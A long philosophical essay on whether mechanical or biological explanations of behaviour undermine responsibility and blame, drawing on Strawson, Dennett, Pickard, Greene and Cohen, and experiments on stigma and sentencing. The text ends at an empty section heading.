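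More recent studies suggest that the effect of a biological explanation depends on what it is compared with. In an experiment, Elliott and Ragsdale (2024) gave a large American sample genetic explanations, environmental ones or both. Environmental explanations reduced expectations of violence and the desire for social distance, and made people more hopeful about treatment. Genetic explanations alone didn't significantly reduce stigma. The gap in earlier experiments may therefore partly reflect the benefits of explaining mental illness by stress, as well as any harm from explaining it by biology.

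Addiction seems to be different. *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma* (2026) describes a study by Burnette and colleagues in which people who attributed addiction to genes were less prejudiced against addicts, less inclined to avoid them, and less likely to see bad character as a cause. Perhaps this is because people who reject a biological explanation of depression tend to blame stress or grief, while people who reject one of addiction often blame weakness or vice. But stigma may not fade as genetic explanations spread. Across American surveys in 1996, 2006 and 2018, belief in genetic causes of alcohol dependence became more common, and so did the belief that bad character causes it.

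Professionals resemble the public in some respects. *Professional Perspectives on Mental Distress* (2025) surveyed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. Those who favoured biological explanations had more stigmatizing attitudes toward patients, but the association was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.18) and doesn't show that the explanations produced the attitudes. Professionals who favoured cognitive-behavioural explanations, which cite habits of thinking and acting, also had slightly more stigmatizing attitudes (0.10), so the association isn't limited to biological explanations.

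### Responsibility without blame

Clinicians who treat personality disorders and addictions see patients who harm themselves and other people. The philosopher Hanna Pickard worked in a Therapeutic Community, where patients and staff run much of the treatment together as a group. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017), she recalls that the staff held members responsible for what they did and made them answer to the Community for it, but didn't blame them. At first she couldn't see how this was possible, though she could understand excusing a man who misused drugs if his addiction made him do it, or blaming him if it didn't.

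Pickard explains the staff's attitude by separating two things that people call blame. Lacey and Pickard (2012), in *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room*, accept that a patient can be blameworthy, meaning that he did wrong, knew what he was doing and had enough control to do otherwise. They argue that nobody has to respond with what they call affective blame, which includes anger, contempt, disgust and the wish to retaliate. People who blame in this way feel entitled to these emotions because of what the other person did. The staff try to avoid both the emotions and the sense of entitlement.

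Suppose Rob, a member of such a community, gets drunk and smashes another member's guitar. The staff ask him why he did it and expect an answer. They may require him to pay for the guitar, and they discuss with him what he could do the next time he feels like that. They also know that his father used to beat him and break his things. According to *The place of free will and agency in psychiatric practice* (2020), Pickard thinks attention to a patient's history helps clinicians avoid blame because it evokes compassion. But the staff don't treat Rob's history as proof that he couldn't help smashing the guitar.

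The staff have a practical reason for holding Rob responsible. Treatment mostly involves getting him to act differently, and it makes no sense to ask this of someone who can't. According to the 2020 commentary, a clinician who doesn't hold a patient responsible for his apparent choices also ends up treating him like a child. This is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing a person as something to manage.

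In Malle's terms, the staff give both Rob's reason for smashing the guitar and the causal history of that reason. They therefore stay mostly within the intentional stance and avoid the hardest version of the problem, in which one person explains an act by reasons and another explains it by events in the brain. Their practice also fits a more hopeful reading of Lebowitz and Ahn's results. Unlike a genetic explanation, a life history describes events that the listener can imagine from the person's point of view, which may be why it seems to increase sympathy even though it also consists of causes.

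Many philosophers would reject Pickard's separation of responsibility from blame. *No Blame No Gain* (2020), which considers whether her ideas apply to medical mistakes, mentions the common view that to be responsible for something bad just *is* to be a fitting target of blame, even if nobody expresses it. Pickard replies that someone with an excuse can be responsible without being blameworthy. The paper adds that if "blame" here implies no judgement of a person's character or motives, it hardly counts as blame. Much of this dispute seems to be about what "blame" means. Even if Rob deserves anger, it doesn't follow that a nurse has to feel it or show it.

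A more serious worry is that responsibility and blame may be hard to separate in practice. The McGill clinicians' ratings of the two rose and fell together, and Glover (2024), in *Exploring the Attribution of Responsibility to Patients Diagnosed With Personality Disorders*, notes that among clinicians, holding these patients responsible seems to go with negative attitudes toward the diagnosis. But the McGill clinicians rated how far the man was to blame, not whether they felt angry with him, so their ratings don't count directly against Pickard. She reports that the staff in her community usually avoided blame, but they had colleagues, training and a duty of care to help them. The owner of the guitar has none of these, so avoiding blame would be a lot to ask of him.

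The staff may also be wrong about how much control a patient has. Miresco and Kirmayer say it is well known that behaviour arising from a personality disorder is hard to change by conscious effort. Lacey and Pickard's argument requires only a "sufficient degree of control", and behaviour that is hard to change may still be possible to change. But treatment working better when everyone assumes that Rob can stop doesn't prove that he could have stopped last Tuesday. The assumption may be plainly false for a man whose antidepressants have made him manic.

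### Is it really a disease?

In the essay *Diseased Thinking* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander, who later became a psychiatrist, proposes a way to settle such cases without deciding how much control anyone has. His example is Sandy, who is very obese. Her husband tells her to stop eating so much and go to the gym, while her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic and recommends a pill and a talk with a surgeon. They seem to disagree about whether obesity is really a disease.

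Alexander thinks this question has no further answer once we know the facts. "Disease" is a name for a cluster of features that usually occur together. A typical disease has a biological cause, is involuntary, rare and unpleasant, divides people sharply into those who have it and those who don't, and responds to treatments such as drugs. Cancer has all of these features. Obesity arguably has a biological cause, is unpleasant and responds to medicine, but it isn't rare, and people's weights vary continuously. Once Sandy's husband and doctor agree on all this, they have nothing left to discover about whether obesity is a disease. They keep arguing because people use the word to decide whether she deserves sympathy and may seek medical help.

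Alexander would decide directly whether to blame someone for a condition and whether to treat it. Since everything people do depends on biology, a biological cause can't by itself excuse someone. Blame should depend on whether praise and criticism can affect the condition. Shouting at a cancer patient won't shrink the tumour, but telling a lazy man to get up and do some work might succeed. Alexander's rule is to condemn people for a condition if doing so makes it less common by enough to justify the hurt feelings, and otherwise to sympathise. He also sees no reason to refuse Sandy a pill that works just because she could in theory lose weight by willpower.

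The proposal avoids the mistake of treating "it's in the brain" as an excuse in itself. Its distinction is also close to Dennett's contrast between giving a man information and shouting in his ear, since both depend on whether words can make a difference. But condemnation works less often than the example of the lazy man suggests. If Nadia stays in bed because she believes she is worthless, telling her that she is worthless will give her another reason to stay there.

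A deeper problem is that the rule counts the effects on everyone, not only on the person condemned. Suppose public contempt for alcoholics frightens many young people away from drink but does nothing to help a man who has been drinking for thirty years. If it deterred enough young people, the rule would require us to despise him for something he can no longer change. Most people would think this unfair, however well it worked. Alexander can reply that this kind of fairness belongs to the idea of desert he wants to give up, but then someone who keeps that idea has no reason to accept his rule.

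Alexander also presents only two options, sympathy or condemnation, but the staff of the Therapeutic Community gave Rob sympathy and still expected him to pay for the guitar.

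## Does explaining an act mechanically change blame and punishment?

The staff of the Therapeutic Community can avoid blaming Rob because their job is to help him, but a court that convicts a man has to decide how severely to punish him. If a neuroscientist can explain the man's crime by the state of his brain, some people conclude that he doesn't deserve blame and that punishing him for retribution makes no sense.

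### Resentment and its excuses

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) approaches blame through everyday feelings. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt much more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that other people show us. We demand some goodwill from the people we deal with, and resent them when they seem not to have shown it. Moral indignation is resentment felt on somebody else's behalf, and guilt is the corresponding feeling in the person who did the harm.

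The man may have an excuse. Perhaps he didn't see her hand, or somebody pushed him. Such excuses change her view of what he did, but she still regards him as someone who can owe her an apology. Other excuses change her view of the man himself. If he were so deluded that he took her hand for a snake, or were a child of three instead of a man, she would probably stop resenting him and start wondering how to keep him from hurting anyone else. Strawson also puts "He wasn't himself" in this group, since it gives us a reason to set aside our usual reactions for a while, as when someone has been under great strain or is acting on a hypnotist's suggestion.

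Excuses about the person lead us towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says of someone we see only in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He contrasts it with the participant attitude, which we take when we are involved in a relationship with the other person. People sometimes take the objective attitude toward normal adults as well, out of curiosity, to decide on a policy, or to get relief from a difficult relationship, but Strawson thinks they can't keep this up for long.

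### Could determinism put an end to resentment?

Strawson then asks whether accepting determinism would, or should, make us give up the reactive attitudes. He says he doesn't know exactly what the thesis of determinism is, but he thinks he can answer the question knowing only that, if the thesis is true, all behaviour is determined in the same sense.

Determinism doesn't imply that everyone who treads on a hand failed to see it or was pushed. Strawson argues that it doesn't imply that everyone is deranged either, because abnormality can't be the universal condition. That argument is inadequate, because a deluded man's excuse is that he can't understand what he is doing, not that his condition is rare. If a whole village went mad from eating mouldy bread, every villager would have an excuse, although madness would be normal there. Strawson later makes the point better by saying that determinism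 doesn't imply that nobody knows what he is doing or that everybody lives in a world of delusion.

He also argues that parents gradually come to hold a growing child responsible for what she does, and that it would be absurd to think this is because less and less of her behaviour is determined. Similarly, a psychoanalyst may suspend moral judgement of a patient whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes. If the treatment works, the patient acts on conscious purposes and the analyst can judge him as she would anyone else, though nobody thinks his behaviour has stopped following the laws of nature.

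People who became convinced of determinism might still take the objective attitude toward everyone. Strawson finds this "practically inconceivable", since human beings couldn't live in such isolation. One might object that the question is whether it would be rational to give up resentment, not whether we could. Strawson replies that our commitment to personal relationships isn't something we chose for a reason, any more than we chose to expect the future to resemble the past. He adds that if we did have a choice, we should decide by what human life would gain or lose, and that the truth of determinism has no bearing on that decision.

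Strawson's argument is a strong defence of resentment in general but a much weaker defence of particular practices, which he accepts people can criticise and change. Europeans gave up duelling but still resented insults, and they might similarly give up prison sentences that serve only as retribution.

The philosophers Strawson calls optimists think that determinism doesn't threaten punishment, because punishment usefully regulates behaviour whether or not determinism is true. Strawson agrees that punishment is useful but thinks they leave out the indignation it expresses. When we are indignant with an offender, we withdraw some of our goodwill and become more willing to see him suffer, but we do so because we still regard him as a member of the moral community who has ignored its demands. This explains why punishment can be a way of taking someone seriously, but it doesn't show how much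 suffering an offender should undergo, or whether he should undergo any that benefits nobody.

### Dennett's correction

Strawson is tempted to describe the tension between the two attitudes as one "between our humanity and our intelligence", but adds that this would distort both. Dennett thinks the distortion comes from linking the mechanical stance with cold intelligence and the intentional stance with emotion. His examples of the chess player and the car owner have already shown that people can take either stance coldly or emotionally. He also points out that people who threaten, trick, bribe or torture others are exploiting their victims' rationality. A blackmailer has to work out what his victim fears and how much the victim would pay to prevent it. He takes the intentional stance toward his victim without any goodwill, while seeing him as a thing to manage.

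People can also take the mechanical stance out of love. A son who no longer tries to reason with his father, who has severe dementia, may notice that his father becomes agitated at about five o'clock and put on music at half past four.

The objective attitude therefore differs from the mechanical stance. A judge who learns how a defendant's brain produced his crime still has to decide what attitude to take toward him. In Dennett's view, she can hold him responsible only if she can also take the intentional stance toward him. Taking that stance isn't enough, since the blackmailer takes it without taking the personal stance.

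### Tom's brother in Cleveland

Some cases are harder to judge because the person is sane except for one belief, which he acquired without any evidence. The philosopher A. I. Melden said that if a surgeon used an electrode to make a man believe he was Napoleon, the man wouldn't be responsible for what he did as a result. Dennett asks why not. The absurdity of the belief isn't enough to excuse him, since we don't excuse people who come to believe absurd things through carelessness. The surgeon's bad intentions don't matter either, because tainted meat or a brain haemorrhage might have had the same effect. And if every belief with such an origin excused the person who acted on it, we could never be sure that anyone was responsible for anything.

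Dennett answers with three stories about Tom, an only child who wakes up believing he has an older brother in Cleveland. To see what they imply, suppose that in each story Tom swears to a court that his late father had two sons, so his stepmother loses part of her inheritance.

| When someone asks about the brother | Is Tom responsible for what he swore? |
|---|---|
| Tom can't think of a name or a face, and realises that he was an only child | Yes |
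| Tom says that his brother is called Sam and recalls their childhood together | It depends on whether he could have found out the truth |
| Tom can't answer, but insists that he is an only child and has a brother | No |

In the story where Tom is baffled, he can still reason normally, so his belief that he has a brother doesn't survive a simple question about it. Dennett would hold him responsible for any rash act before then, such as swearing that he has a brother, because people should check the beliefs they rely on before doing anything important.

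When Tom can talk about Sam, the surgeon has given him many beliefs that support one another and removed others that would conflict. If Tom can still reason, we have to ask whether he took reasonable care. For example, he may have had a family photograph album on his shelf with no Sam in it. But if a sensible man taking normal care wouldn't have discovered the deception, Tom has the same excuse as the man who gave up his house because of a forged deed.

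In the remaining story, Tom contradicts himself and doesn't mind. Nobody can reason with him about his brother, so Dennett excuses him on the grounds of insanity.

The surgeon caused Tom's belief in all three stories, so its having a mechanical cause can't settle whether Tom is responsible. His responsibility depends on whether he can examine the belief and give it up. Dennett even denies that anyone can simply implant a belief, because for something to be a person's belief, he must have endorsed it, if only by failing to reject it when it conflicts with the rest of what he thinks.

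Dennett extends this to desires, where it is less convincing. He says an implanted desire is either fixed, in which case Tom isn't responsible for where it leads him, or open to argument, in which case he is responsible for keeping it. But facts can't refute a taste for gambling the way they can refute a belief that he has a brother. Suppose the surgeon gives Tom a taste for gambling that he could resist with some effort, and he gambles away his rent money. Most people would probably blame him less than a man who had acquired the same taste by visiting casinos, and Dennett's two options don't allow for that difference.

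### Basil Fawlty and the faulty criminal

In *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, Richard Dawkins (2006) argues that a scientific view of the brain leaves no room for blame. He points out that when a computer goes wrong, we look for the damaged component and replace it rather than punish the computer. Basil Fawlty warns his stalled car, counts to three, gives it one more chance and then thrashes it. We laugh at him, as we may laugh at King Xerxes, who sentenced the sea to 300 lashes for wrecking his bridge of ships. Dawkins asks why we don't also laugh at a judge who punishes a murderer.

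Courts already accept insanity as a defence, and lawyers plead a client's unhappy childhood. Dawkins thinks that distinguishing full from diminished responsibility makes no sense, because every crime results from earlier conditions acting through the criminal's body, genes and surroundings. He argues that we should regard murderers and vandals as "faulty units that need fixing or replacing". He suggests that ideas like blame evolved as part of a useful fiction, in which we treat people as intentional agents to avoid a truer but longer analysis. He expects humanity to outgrow the fiction, but doubts that he ever will. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, whom *Mechanical Choices* (2023) quotes, takes a similar view: "Criminals should always be treated as incapable of having acted otherwise."

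One reply is that Basil's warning is funny because a car can't heed it. Threatening a person with punishment can work because it gives him a reason to act differently. Some would-be thieves stay honest because they know what a court might do to them. Deterrence is a good reason to have punishments, but Dawkins is attacking retribution. He could agree that courts should deter thieves and still object to making them suffer as payback.

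A better reply is that Dawkins hasn't justified the word "faulty". The laws of physics govern brains that work well as much as brains that don't. A man who poisons his aunt for her money may reason perfectly well about doses, wills and alibis, and a neurologist who examined him might find nothing to repair. Dawkins has treated the existence of a mechanism as evidence of a breakdown, a confusion that Dennett meant to expose with his calculator example. If Dawkins calls the poisoner faulty simply because he murders people, he is judging the man's conduct, and the comparison with a flooded carburettor no longer supports his argument.

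Repair also lacks the limits that we expect of punishment. A prison sentence for shoplifting is short because shoplifting isn't very serious, but repair continues until it works. If courts only repaired people, they might hold a stubborn shoplifter for longer than a murderer who responded quickly to treatment. Dennett asks what we should say if mass hypnosis could make people give up killing. Many would accept it to save lives, but it would change people without giving them any reason to change.

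These replies show that a court can sensibly hold the poisoner responsible, but not that he deserves to suffer. A judge could treat him as Pickard's colleagues treated their patients, requiring him to answer for the murder without wanting revenge.

### Greene and Cohen's Mr Puppet

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, reach a conclusion close to Dawkins's but accept more of the case against him. They agree that existing legal doctrine can, in principle, cope with anything neuroscientists discover. But they think most people's support for retribution depends on a belief that criminals make free choices that physical causes don't determine. They expect neuroscience to weaken this belief by vividly illustrating old arguments rather than by adding new ones. They predict that people will then favour punishment that does some good, such as preventing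 crime, over punishment that gives criminals what they deserve, and they would welcome this change.

Their main example is Mr Puppet, whom a team of scientists designed to be a criminal by choosing his genes and arranging his upbringing. He commits a murder. Greene and Cohen expect us to feel that he isn't really responsible, even though he is as rational as other criminals. They argue that other criminals' genes and upbringing were also outside their control, so we shouldn't hold them responsible either. The course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) observe that the argument relies heavily on this case, because Greene and Cohen don't seem to have another way of showing that people implicitly think causes exclude responsibility.

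Mr Puppet resembles Tom, and Dennett's treatment of Tom suggests an answer. Suppose that Mr Puppet got the same genes and upbringing by chance, so that he is an ordinary murderer with an unfortunate past. Greene and Cohen would say that this ordinary murderer must be as innocent as Mr Puppet, but Dennett could say that Mr Puppet must be as guilty as the ordinary murderer, provided that he can weigh reasons equally well. The example can't show which of them is right. It may also mislead us because it includes other people to blame. The scientists wanted a murder and arranged for someone to commit it, like a gang leader who brings up a boy to kill. We can blame them without deciding that the killer is innocent.

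*Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* (2019) objects to using brain science to overturn responsibility. It argues that the step from explaining behaviour to judging it is far from obvious, and that criminal responsibility doesn't rest on free will. Greene and Cohen could accept this as an account of current law, because their prediction is about what ordinary people will want from the law.

Dennett later defended desert in an exchange with the philosopher Bruce Waller and the writer Tom Clark. According to the blog post *Moral Responsibility and Rational Agency* (2012), he compares responsibility to a contract in which anyone who takes part in society as a rational agent tacitly accepts its rules, and so deserves the stated penalty for breaking them. On his view, a judge can punish an offender for the breach alone, without calculating whether that punishment will do any good, because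 the system as a whole does good. Clark thinks that someone who justifies punishment by its results can't also appeal to desert. Waller thinks it is unfair to make people suffer for what they were bound to do.

Clark's charge of inconsistency seems mistaken. A referee can penalize a player for breaking the rules, even though the rules exist to make a better game. But Dennett's defence makes desert depend on which penalties a useful system needs. If shorter sentences worked just as well, his defence would give no reason to keep the longer ones, so in practice it is closer to Greene and Cohen's view than to retribution.

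### Does reading about the brain make people less punitive?

Greene later helped test the prediction. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) began with a survey of 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), but no more supportive of punishment that benefits society (−0.02). Conservative views on social issues predicted support for retribution better than belief in free will did.

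In two experiments, some students read a text that presented human behaviour as mechanical, while others read something unrelated. They all then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. They learned that he would first undergo two years of treatment, which was almost certain to stop him offending again, and that keeping him locked up afterwards wouldn't deter anyone else, so retribution was the main reason left for a prison sentence. The students chose among seven options, from no prison (1) to life without parole (7).

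| Students | Mechanistic text | Average sentence after it | Average after a neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | A passage by Francis Crick rejecting free will | 2.91 | 3.96 |
| 88 | Two articles on brain activity and conscious intention | 3.10 | 3.83 |

Crick's readers chose a sentence about one step lower, which Shariff and colleagues describe as roughly halving it, because option 3 was five years and option 4 was ten. The wide gap between the options makes the difference sound dramatic. In the experiment with the articles, students also rated how much the man was to blame, and the average fell from 6.03 to 5.48 out of 7, which is still high. In a further study, summarised in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?*, students recommended shorter sentences after a term of introductory neuroscience, but not after a term of geography.

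Later experiments have mostly failed to support these results. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts and videos against free will weakened people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. But in the nine experiments that measured punishment, they reduced punishment by only 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. In the original experiment, Crick's passage reduced punishment by 0.82, far outside that interval. The larger experiments tended to show no effect, and correcting for this pattern brought the estimated effect down to zero.

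Strawson would have expected this, since he doubted that a theory could lead people to give up their reactive attitudes. But the experiments are a weak test of his view. The participants' beliefs changed only slightly, and the change seemed to fade before the end of the session. Reading a few pages by Crick is also different from being convinced for years that nobody has free will. And Greene and Cohen predicted a slow change in a whole society, which no experiment of this kind can rule out.

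### Causes, and causes that bypass people

Another problem with the texts in these experiments is that they go beyond the claim that behaviour has causes. The articles that the 88 students read described brain scans in which people's movements did not match their sense of having intended them. A reader could easily conclude that conscious intentions have no effect on what people do. If that were true, the murderer's reasons would have had as little to do with the killing as the epileptic's had with his kick.

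The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has tested whether people think any cause of a decision reduces responsibility, or only causes that bypass a person's reasons. In a 2007 study with Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran, participants read about beings whose decisions were completely caused. Some read that the causes were chemical reactions and neural processes, and others that they were the beings' own thoughts, desires and plans. The second group was more willing to hold the beings responsible.

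Nahmias and Dylan Murray later asked people directly whether, in a determined world, what someone wants has any effect on what he does. Those who denied that anyone in such a world was responsible also tended to say that wants had no effect there. Nahmias and Murray think these people had misunderstood determinism, which implies only that wants have causes. If so, many people who seem to think that causes excuse everyone are making the mistake that Malcolm made about the man on the ladder. David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied in 2013 that, conversely, people who already think determinism rules out free choice may infer that wants and decisions have no effect. The correlation fits either account, but the comparison between neural and psychological causes is harder for Rose and Nichols to explain, because the participants' judgements changed while determinism stayed the same.

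### Explaining one offender's brain

In court, an expert witness is more likely to testify that the defendant's brain differs from other people's than that everyone's behaviour has physical causes. In Strawson's terms, the claim about the defendant's brain is an excuse about the person, so it has a better chance of changing the sentence than the general claim does.

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, in a hypothetical case based on a real one. Some of the judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his condition. The average sentence was 13.93 years without this testimony and 12.83 years with it. With the testimony, the share of judges who mentioned any mitigating factor rose from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent, and judges treated psychopathy itself as less of a reason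 for a harsher sentence.

The effect was modest, about 8 per cent of the sentence. One reason may be that the same evidence suggests the man is less to blame but will stay dangerous. One judge concluded that the factors "balance out", according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Legal scholars had feared that the danger would outweigh the excuse and lengthen sentences. Studies of psychopathic and schizophrenic offenders had found no sign of this, notes *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control*, which reports an experiment on impulsive offenders.

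A judge who can only choose a number of years has to account for both blame and danger in that number. Allen and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 experiment with 330 participants, described in Science Trends' *Neurobiological Evidence in Sentencing Decisions*. Participants who read that the defendant had a neurobiological disorder gave him less prison time but more involuntary hospital time than those who read that his disorder was psychological. A neurobiological explanation might therefore reduce his blame without freeing him any sooner, as we would expect if people see him as someone to repair rather than punish.

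The kind of cause also affects how harshly people judge an offender. In two studies published in 2018, Philip Robbins and Paul Litton described offenders with a mental disorder that inclined them to antisocial behaviour. Participants judged them more harshly if the disorder was genetic than if it came from childhood abuse or an accident. Robbins and Litton explain this by the tendency to see people either as agents who do harm or as victims who suffer it. A child who suffers a head injury is a victim, but a gene doesn't seem to make someone a victim, because the person never existed without it.

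A mechanical explanation can't have made the difference by itself, since a head injury is as mechanical a cause as a gene. Robbins and Litton also expected participants to blame abused offenders less than those who had been in accidents, because the abused offenders had been harmed deliberately, but the results didn't support this.

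## Can people take the mechanical stance toward themselves?

People can take the mechanical stance toward themselves as well as toward others, by looking at their own behaviour as something with causes and a track record. Suppose Clare's daughter asks her to promise to stop smoking. Clare has stopped four times before and started again within two months each time. She also knows that most people who try to stop fail.

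Clare can ask what she *will* do about smoking and answer as an insurer would, by looking at her own record and at what happens to other smokers. She can also ask what *to* do, and answer by thinking about her lungs, her daughter, and how much she enjoys a cigarette after dinner. If her daughter asks "Are you going to stop?" and Clare replies "Probably not, going by the last four times", she has answered only the first question, and her daughter could fairly complain that Clare hasn't decided anything.

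If Clare never asked the second question, she would be taking only the mechanical stance toward herself. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can do this.

### Can anyone state that mechanism is true?

Malcolm thought that a complete neural explanation of behaviour would leave no room for reasons. He also argued that if mechanism is true, nobody does anything intentionally, and so nobody ever states anything. Stating something requires uttering a sentence intentionally, which is why someone who mumbles in her sleep hasn't stated anything. On his view, a neurologist who tells a conference that mechanism is true therefore provides a counterexample to it.

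Malcolm thinks the act of stating mechanism contradicts the theory, though the theory doesn't contradict itself. He accepts that the universe might have contained only organisms whose every movement had a neural explanation. He compares stating mechanism with saying "I am unconscious", which Clare can't truly say about herself, although a nurse can say it about her. But nobody can consistently state that mechanism is true, or even that it may be. The neurologist could exempt herself and apply mechanism only to other people, but then she would have to give up the claim that her laws cover everyone.

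Malcolm adds a second paradox. The neurologist presumably believes in mechanism because of her experiments. But if mechanism is true, the experiments can't be *her reason* for saying so, though something may have caused her to say it. She can't avoid this problem by replacing words like "assert" and "intentionally" with more scientific ones. Malcolm writes that a mechanist's motto ought to be "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent," because on his view, if mechanism is true, no sounds or marks mean anything. The neurologist would then have no concepts to replace.

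Dennett replies that a mechanist could not consistently follow this motto. People follow mottos for reasons, and they use "therefore" when they draw a conclusion. A mechanist who kept quiet because Malcolm had convinced her would still be acting for a reason.

Malcolm admits that his paradoxes don't show mechanism to be false. In a postscript, he adds that he isn't entirely convinced that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and he hopes somebody will show convincingly that they don't. This is a large concession, because both paradoxes depend on displacement. If Clare can light a cigarette both because she wants one and because of the state of her brain, the neurologist can say that mechanism is true both because her experiments led her to that conclusion and because of the state of her own brain. Malcolm's case for displacement fails, so he hasn't shown that the neurologist's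 statement is absurd.

A weaker conclusion still holds. Stuart Hampshire, whom Dennett quotes, held that nobody can gain knowledge by observation without deciding to test it, even if only by looking at something from another angle. As Dennett puts the argument, having a view of the world requires having beliefs, which requires having intentions, which requires regarding oneself as a rational agent. Wilfrid Sellars similarly argued that replacing the everyday picture of people with the scientific one would mean rejecting the scientific picture's own foundation.

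The step from beliefs to intentions is the least obvious, because we can perhaps imagine a creature that takes in information and never does anything. The step is more plausible if intentions include decisions about what to investigate and whether to trust the results. A neurologist who studies scans of her own brain has to make such decisions constantly, and she can't make them by predicting what she will decide.

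Dennett concludes that persons can't adopt "exclusive mechanism", which would mean giving up the intentional stance altogether. He warns that this doesn't imply that human beings are an exception to mechanism, since someone who can't help seeing herself as an agent may still have a brain that obeys the laws of physics. Nor does it imply that somebody will always be taking the intentional stance, because we might all turn into zombies next week. The argument also allows Clare to take the mechanical stance toward her smoking, as long as she doesn't take it toward everything she does.

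### Porridge or prunes

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay argues that people can't treat their own choices as already settled, even if physics settles them. He imagines a "super-observer" who knows every detail of a person's brain and surroundings and can calculate without limit. Suppose the super-observer works out that Clare is about to choose porridge for breakfast rather than prunes, writes "porridge" on a card and hands it to her. Reading the card changes her brain, so his calculation, which was about a brain that hadn't read the card, no longer applies. If he revises the calculation to allow for the card's effect, he will then have to allow for the effect of that revision, and MacKay thinks he will never finish.

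MacKay uses this to separate voluntary from involuntary actions. If Clare is about to sneeze, the observer can hand her a card predicting it, and she can't make the prediction false. If the card predicts what she will choose for breakfast, she can reconsider her choice after reading it.

However, the observer can sometimes avoid an endless calculation by working out what Clare would choose after reading each card and looking for one whose prediction would come true. Whether he finds one depends on what she is like.

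| Clare's attitude | Her choice after reading "porridge" | Her choice after reading "prunes" | Which card comes true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hates being predictable | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |
| She goes along with predictions | Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| She can't stand prunes | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |

MacKay's argument works for the Clare who hates being predictable. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink objects that some predictions may already account for the effects of telling the person, and the other two rows show how. MacKay answered that in such cases Clare would be right to believe the card but wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would change the brain state on which the prediction depended.

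This answer works for the Clare who goes along with predictions, because she might have chosen something else if she had doubted the card. It doesn't work for the Clare who can't stand prunes. Disbelieving the card would change her brain, but she would still have porridge, so the prediction would be right whether or not she believed it, and she would be right to accept it. But she can't use the card instead of choosing, because it comes true through her dislike of prunes, which is also her reason for having porridge.

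MacKay's conclusion is also limited. He accepts that if Clare's brain is fully determinate, an observer who keeps quiet could predict what she will do, even if she hates being predictable. He argues that this makes her no less responsible, because the observer has only deprived her of the chance to prove him wrong. He also makes the good point that if her choice is rational, we should expect it to follow from the state her brain was in as she weighed the options. But the power to defy predictions can't be what makes her responsible, because an engineer could give a lamp the same power by making it switch on when somebody types "off" and off when somebody types "on".

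Dennett similarly concludes that, because no system can contain a complete and true description of itself, there is "no complete biography of my future I would be right to accept". But he agrees with the philosopher David Pears that people can make ordinary predictions about their own decisions. Clare, for example, can be almost certain that she will choose coffee tomorrow. Fink thinks the only uncertainty a free choice requires is the chooser's own, while she is deliberating. He even allows that she might learn the outcome, think about something else for a while, and then go back to weighing the options, though he admits this would seem "a little schizophrenic".

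MacKay's argument gives Clare little comfort about her smoking. It applies to a prediction based on a scan of her brain, which would go out of date as soon as she heard the result. The figures on relapse come from other smokers. Most of those who relapsed had probably also heard how hard it is to stop, so the figures already include the effect of the warning.

### Hiding the cigarettes

People often take the mechanical stance toward part of their own behaviour. Clare knows that if she has a drink in her hand and cigarettes in the drawer, she will smoke despite her reasons not to, so she gives the cigarettes to a neighbour before dinner. Similarly, a builder whose jobs always take twice as long as he plans may double his next estimate without knowing why he is slow.

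Vavova (2018), in *From Outside of Ethics*, calls steps like Clare's "strategic choice", which means avoiding temptation rather than resisting it. For example, some gamblers pay casinos to ban them, and some writers install an app that blocks the internet. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't go to the sirens.

These people are mostly taking the design stance. They predict what they will do from how they tend to go wrong, as the asylum attendant did with his contrary patient. But a precaution can also rely on the person being rational later. Suppose Clare gives a friend £200 and asks him to donate it to a party she loathes if she smokes. She is giving her later self a reason not to smoke, and she expects to respond to it. A deadline can work either way. A writer may ask for one because she won't want to let her editor down, or because she has noticed that she works faster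 when a date is near. A nicotine patch, by contrast, acts on Clare's craving whether or not she thinks about the patch.

Even when Clare treats her evening self as a mechanism, she does so for a reason. She wants to stop smoking and believes she won't if the packet stays in the drawer. This is less troubling than managing someone else because she is both the person managing and the person being managed. If Clare books a hypnotist to stop her wanting to smoke, the hypnosis may bypass her reasons, but she had reasons for booking it. If the government hypnotised her without asking, nobody would have reasoned with her at any point.

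Baumeister (2017) reviews research on addicted smokers and finds that their smoking still shows many signs of voluntary behaviour, and that they generally seem able to stop. Clare would therefore be wrong to think of her next cigarette as involuntary, like a sneeze. Baumeister suggests that addictive smoking may be like a habit that takes its usual course unless the smoker makes a specific effort against it. This supports Clare's view that stopping is up to her, but that she will probably smoke if she does nothing about it.

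Other people can also take too mechanical a view of smokers. *Don't try to quit cold turkey* argues that English health authorities undermined smokers' sense of agency by telling them not to try to stop without help. Such advice might be self-fulfilling for some people, like the card for the Clare who goes along with predictions, because a smoker who thinks she can't stop alone may never try. But if help improves her chances, telling her so gives her a reason to use it.

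### Promising against the evidence

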